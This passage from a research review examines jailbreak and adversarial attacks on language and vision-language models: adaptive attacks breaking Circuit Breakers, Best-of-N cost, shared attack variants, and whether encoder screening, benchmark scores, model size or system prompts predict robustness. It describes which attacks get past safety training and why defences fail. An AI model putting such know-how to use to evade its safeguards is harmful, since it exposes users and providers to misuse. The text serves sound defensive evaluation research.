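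These experiments usually changed the permitted inputs along with the search, so they cannot show how much of the increase came from searching harder. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a result that comes closer to isolating the search. The developers of Circuit Breakers attacked the models' token embeddings in their original evaluation. Schwinn and Geisler later attacked the embeddings again, with three changes to the procedure, and succeeded every time on both released models. Both attacks perturbed the same part of the model, so most of the original robustness figure must have reflected a weak attack.

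All these defences were trained with the attacker's goal in mind. If their low attack success rates rose under an adaptive search, then similarly low rates for generic training, measured with standard attacks, are no more trustworthy until someone has tried to break that defence.

### Does it help to raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders can reply that a breakable defence can still be useful. If each try takes effort c and succeeds with probability p, one success takes an average effort of c/p. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% raises the expected number of tries from 100 to 1,000, and some attackers will give up. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for detectors, which they consider a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attackers.

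Best-of-N provides some support. With 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama-3-8B model with Circuit Breakers and 94% against Llama 3.1 8B without them. The models differ in more than the defence, but the gap is large. However, the attack cost little to run. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 running it on GPT-4o with 100 tries per request, and it succeeded on half the requests.

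Three features of real attacks weaken the argument. First, breaking a defence takes less effort as attacks improve, and a stronger attack may even be faster. Schlarmann and colleagues' new captioning attack took 40 minutes on average, compared with just over five hours for the weaker one it replaced. Second, attackers can share what they find. A successful Best-of-N variant worked again about 20% of the time, so someone who copied a typical one would need only about five tries. Third, an attacker with a downloaded copy of a model can fail as often as they like without a provider noticing and closing their account.

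Evaluations from 2026 leave the size of the benefit uncertain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes current robustness as "bounded rather than absolute" and sensitive to the attacker's budget, which is consistent with defences that make attacks harder without stopping determined attackers. *Systematic Evaluation* found that one defence, which paraphrases each request before the model answers it, cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 60% with the defence and 50% without it, although that result is provisional because it relies on a simple rule-based judge. Defenders cannot assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another.

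Most published tests are not designed to show whether robustness survives a stronger search. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys measured attacks only by success rate. A more useful test would run the same adaptive attack on one model with and without the defence, and report how many tries, how much computing and how much human time each success took. Whether the extra effort is enough protection depends on the harm. A tenfold increase could make an attack impractical for a spammer who needs thousands of answers, but it may barely slow someone who needs only one.

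## Can transfer be predicted before the attack is run?

A thorough adaptive attack takes time and expertise, and a developer choosing among dozens of encoders or chatbots can't run one on every candidate. A quicker, simpler measurement that predicted the result would help, even if it only ruled out the worst candidates. Researchers have tried to predict attack results from an encoder's features, from benchmark scores, from harmless answers and from model size.

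### Matching a robust encoder to CLIP

Malik and colleagues propose screening robust encoders before paying to train a chatbot around each one. A robust encoder turns picture x into a vector φᵣ(x), and CLIP turns it into φ_c(x), but the two use different coordinates. The screening test leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a linear map W, so that the mapped robust features point the same way as CLIP's:

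$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

B is the number of pictures in a batch. (The paper's appendix gives the loss as the squared distance between the vectors, which would also match their lengths.) The encoder can then do zero-shot classification as CLIP does, classifying pictures without labelled examples for the task. Malik's team measured its accuracy under a ten-step attack at 1/255 that pushed each picture away from the correct class name.

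Two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, ranked highest. Other researchers had adversarially trained them on web image-text pairs and then on ImageNet. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did worse. When the team put three of the ranked robust encoders into LLaVA, their order stayed the same. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the average captioning score was 34.4 with AdvXL-G, 32.9 with AdvXL-H and 7.3 with ViT-B/16, which was trained only on ImageNet. Visual question-answering accuracy followed the same order.

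Three encoders are a weak test of a forecast. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G share a training recipe, so the main finding is that ViT-B/16 came last, which would happen one time in three if the order were random. The published diagnostic results don't include either of the best performers in LLaVA, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H.

The evidence that the forecast predicts misuse is weaker still, because the team checked it mainly on captions and question answering. The diagnostic attack also uses a sixteenth of the smallest budget in their jailbreak tests. In the 2025 tests, two encoders, apparently the same two that ranked highest, differed by a factor of two in toxic outputs, although the label on one of those counts is uncertain.

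The map W can also hide a weakness. If an attack moves the robust features far in a direction that W sends to zero, zero-shot accuracy doesn't change. But LLaVA learns its own projection from the encoder's features and may use that direction.

### Feature movement over a wider set

Measuring the movement directly avoids this problem. Sihui Dai, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal supplied the theory in 2022, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let 𝒮 be the perturbation set used in training and 𝒯 a wider set that contains it. The variation of a feature extractor h over 𝒯 is the average, across pictures, of the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions:

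$$V(\mathcal{T})=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\delta,\delta'\in\mathcal{T}}\big\|h(x+\delta)-h(x+\delta')\big\|$$

If the loss changes by at most K for each unit the features move, the average worst-case losses over the two sets satisfy

$$L_{\mathcal{T}}-L_{\mathcal{S}}\ \le\ K\,V(\mathcal{T})$$

The proof is that the worst perturbation in 𝒮 and the worst in 𝒯 both belong to 𝒯, so the features they produce can't be further apart than the maximum distance for any two perturbations in 𝒯.

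Measuring variation would have revealed the flaw in the earlier two-feature example, where classification accuracy under attack looked perfect. A perturbation of size 4/255 could move the second feature by 7.8 in either direction, a variation of about 15.7.

However, no one can measure V(𝒯) without knowing which attack is coming. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal assume that variation over the wider set is bounded by a function of variation over the training set, and they penalise variation over the training set during adversarial training. This improved robustness to several attacks left out of training. The assumption is least likely to hold when a new attack changes features that the training attack barely affects. For misuse, L_𝒮 must also be the attacker's own loss, so a low classification loss under attack isn't enough.

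Another approach is to broaden the training set so that fewer attacks fall outside it. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi replaced the pixel limit with a limit on perceptual distance, which they measured by comparing two pictures' activations inside a neural network. This measure correlates well with human judgements of how visible a change is, and a single limit on it covers pixel noise, slight warping and changes of colour. They tested their classifiers on five attacks not used in training. When the attacker could choose among all five, the classifiers' accuracy was more than double that of the next best model.

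Two years later, every defence in MultiRobustBench still failed almost completely against at least one attack, so none offered general protection. A perceptual limit also doesn't constrain a user who can upload any picture.

### Benchmark scores and jailbreak resistance

If generic robustness carried over to misuse, models that score high on generic robustness tests would tend to resist jailbreaks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of score while studying whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. The table gives each test's rank correlation with capability, with every test scored so that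 higher means safer.

| Test | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Text questions chosen because earlier models failed them | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Typing errors, word swaps, paraphrases and inserted sentences | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word-level attacks | 0.46 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Misuse | −0.31 |
| TAP | Misuse | −0.43 |
| GCG | Misuse | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.98 |
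| Projected gradient descent at 8/255 | Optimised pixel changes | −0.42 |

More capable chat models did better on the older text tests and worse against jailbreaks. The perturbations in AdvGLUE seem to have little effect on how it ranks models, since the ordinary version of the same questions had a correlation of 0.62.

These are correlations with capability, but they also limit how closely a generic test could track jailbreak resistance. For a generic test A, jailbreak resistance J and capability C, all measured on the same models,

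$$r_{AJ}\ \le\ r_{AC}\,r_{JC}+\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{JC}^2)}$$

Among these models, ANLI's correlation with jailbreak resistance can be at most 0.17 for TAP, 0.29 for human-written jailbreaks and 0.32 for GCG, so ANLI could not have predicted it well. The maximum for AdvGLUE++ and GCG is 0.72, so AdvGLUE++ may or may not be a good predictor of GCG resistance. Projected gradient descent and GCG both correlate negatively with capability, but the first was measured on image classifiers and the second on chatbots, so the shared sign doesn't show that either predicts the other.

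The negative correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance has not appeared in newer models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of +0.08 across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 on an expanded panel of 41, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The study used different jailbreaks and a different capability score than earlier work, so the change may not come from the models alone.

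Their study also compares jailbreak resistance with results on two agent benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent measures resistance to prompt injection. After adjustment for capability, jailbreak resistance correlated at 0.72 with safety on AgentHarm and at 0.21 with robustness on InjecAgent. One benchmark thus seems to predict another better when both test the same attacker goal than when both merely involve adversarial input. But the interval for the AgentHarm correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and the comparisons used only 19 and 21 models.

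How benchmarks are scored can also create or hide agreement between them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests graded by a language model. ANLI has fixed correct labels, while jailbreak tests need a judge, so some of the gap between them in Ren's data may come from scoring format.

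Even tests with similar aims can give different results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying abilities fitted the results better than one. HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests, fell under different abilities, although the two abilities correlated at 0.65. A forecast of "jailbreak resistance" may therefore hold on one benchmark but not another.

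### Forecasts from harmless answers

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) report a more encouraging result that doesn't rely on robustness scores. They sent the same prompts to 79 models, converted the answers into vectors, and used these to place the models in an eight-dimensional space where models with similar answers are close together. They then forecast how often jailbreaks would succeed against a new model from the known success rates of its five nearest neighbours. Forecasts based on harmless prompts were about as accurate as those based on a typical category of harmful prompts.

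This suggests that a model's general manner of answering carries information about its safety training. Attack tests are still necessary, because someone must already have attacked the neighbouring models. The study's best-known figure also depends on attacking the new model. With 50 prompts, the full method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.25. It gave 84% of the weight to the success rate of those prompts, which came mostly from the attacks themselves.

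Transfer will probably be hard to predict for new defences. Sheshadri's latent adversarial training penalised any change in the model's predictions on ordinary requests, but greatly changed its response to attacks. A map built from answers to ordinary requests would therefore place the defended model next to the undefended original and give both nearly the same forecast.

### Model size and unseen attacks

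Model size is the easiest property to look up. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it predicts robustness, mostly using language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Without adversarial training, whether larger models were more robust depended on the task. The GCG attack succeeded on almost every film review against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

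The team then trained models of different sizes against GCG, which added ten tokens to the end of each text, and tested them on attacks they had not trained against:

- Protection carried over at every size to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a suffix.
- When GCG's tokens went 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
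- When the tokens went at the beginning, protection did not carry over reliably at any size, although the team ran this expensive test only once.

The last two tests used the same attacker goal and search method, so the position of the tokens accounts for the difference in results. Larger models did better against attacks that differed slightly from those in training, but not against attacks that differed more. At every model size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the computation used for adversarial training by increasing their own less than twofold, although this advantage was smaller against larger models.

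Those experiments measured classification errors. For jailbreaks, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, dated November 2026, compares seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success (p = 0.12). With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about ±0.79 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the study can neither establish a link nor rule one out. Wang's team had the same problem with a small sample. Two of their safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18.

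The choice of judge changed the ranking much more than it changed the correlation with model size. A judge that looked for refusal phrases rated Llama-3.1-8B the most vulnerable of the seven models, with attacks succeeding 40.8% of the time. A language model that read the answers put the rate at 18.4%, which made Llama-3.1-8B the second safest. The phrase-matching judge had counted 49 of Llama's refusals as successful attacks because they used curly apostrophes and it recognised only straight ones. The correlation with size is still about −0.63 when calculated from the phrase-matching judge's figures. Neither judge has been validated against human labels.

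Predicting transfer may also require knowing the attacker's capability as well as the target's size or capability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A forecast based on this capability gap is out of date once attackers get a better model.

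### The same model in a different operating state

In all these forecasts, robustness is treated as a fixed property of a model. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, show how much it can vary with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They built jailbreaks against seven open models that had no system prompt, then reused them after adding one that described a personality and had nothing to do with safety.

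In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one system prompt describing a personality made the attack more successful. On Llama-2-7B, a prompt describing a conscientious personality raised the success rate of Andriushchenko's random-search attack from 2% to 58%, but it raised PAIR's by only four percentage points and did not raise AutoDAN's. However, one of the personalities lowered AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 54% without a system prompt to 2%.

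The models date from 2023 and 2024, but Helm's team found a similar spread with the newer Gemma-3-4B, where attack success ranged from 22% to 80% across 100 system prompts. A score measured without a system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the robustness of a product built on the same model.

The clean baseline did not predict attack success in Park's experiments, since harmful requests without a jailbreak failed every time under every prompt. The model's internal activations were more informative. For Llama-2-13B under the random-search attack, the team trained a linear classifier to separate successful from failed jailbreaks, using the activations at the last token before the model answered. The average position of the activations along the classifier's axis correlated strongly with attack success across the six operating states (r = 0.94). The correlation was 0.61 on role prompts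 written by ordinary users, which the classifier had not seen.

The method forecasts the answer before the model writes it. But the activations came from prompts that already contained the jailbreak, and the classifier learned from attacks whose outcomes were known. The method could help a developer monitor a deployed chatbot for a familiar attack, but it can't replace the first round of testing.
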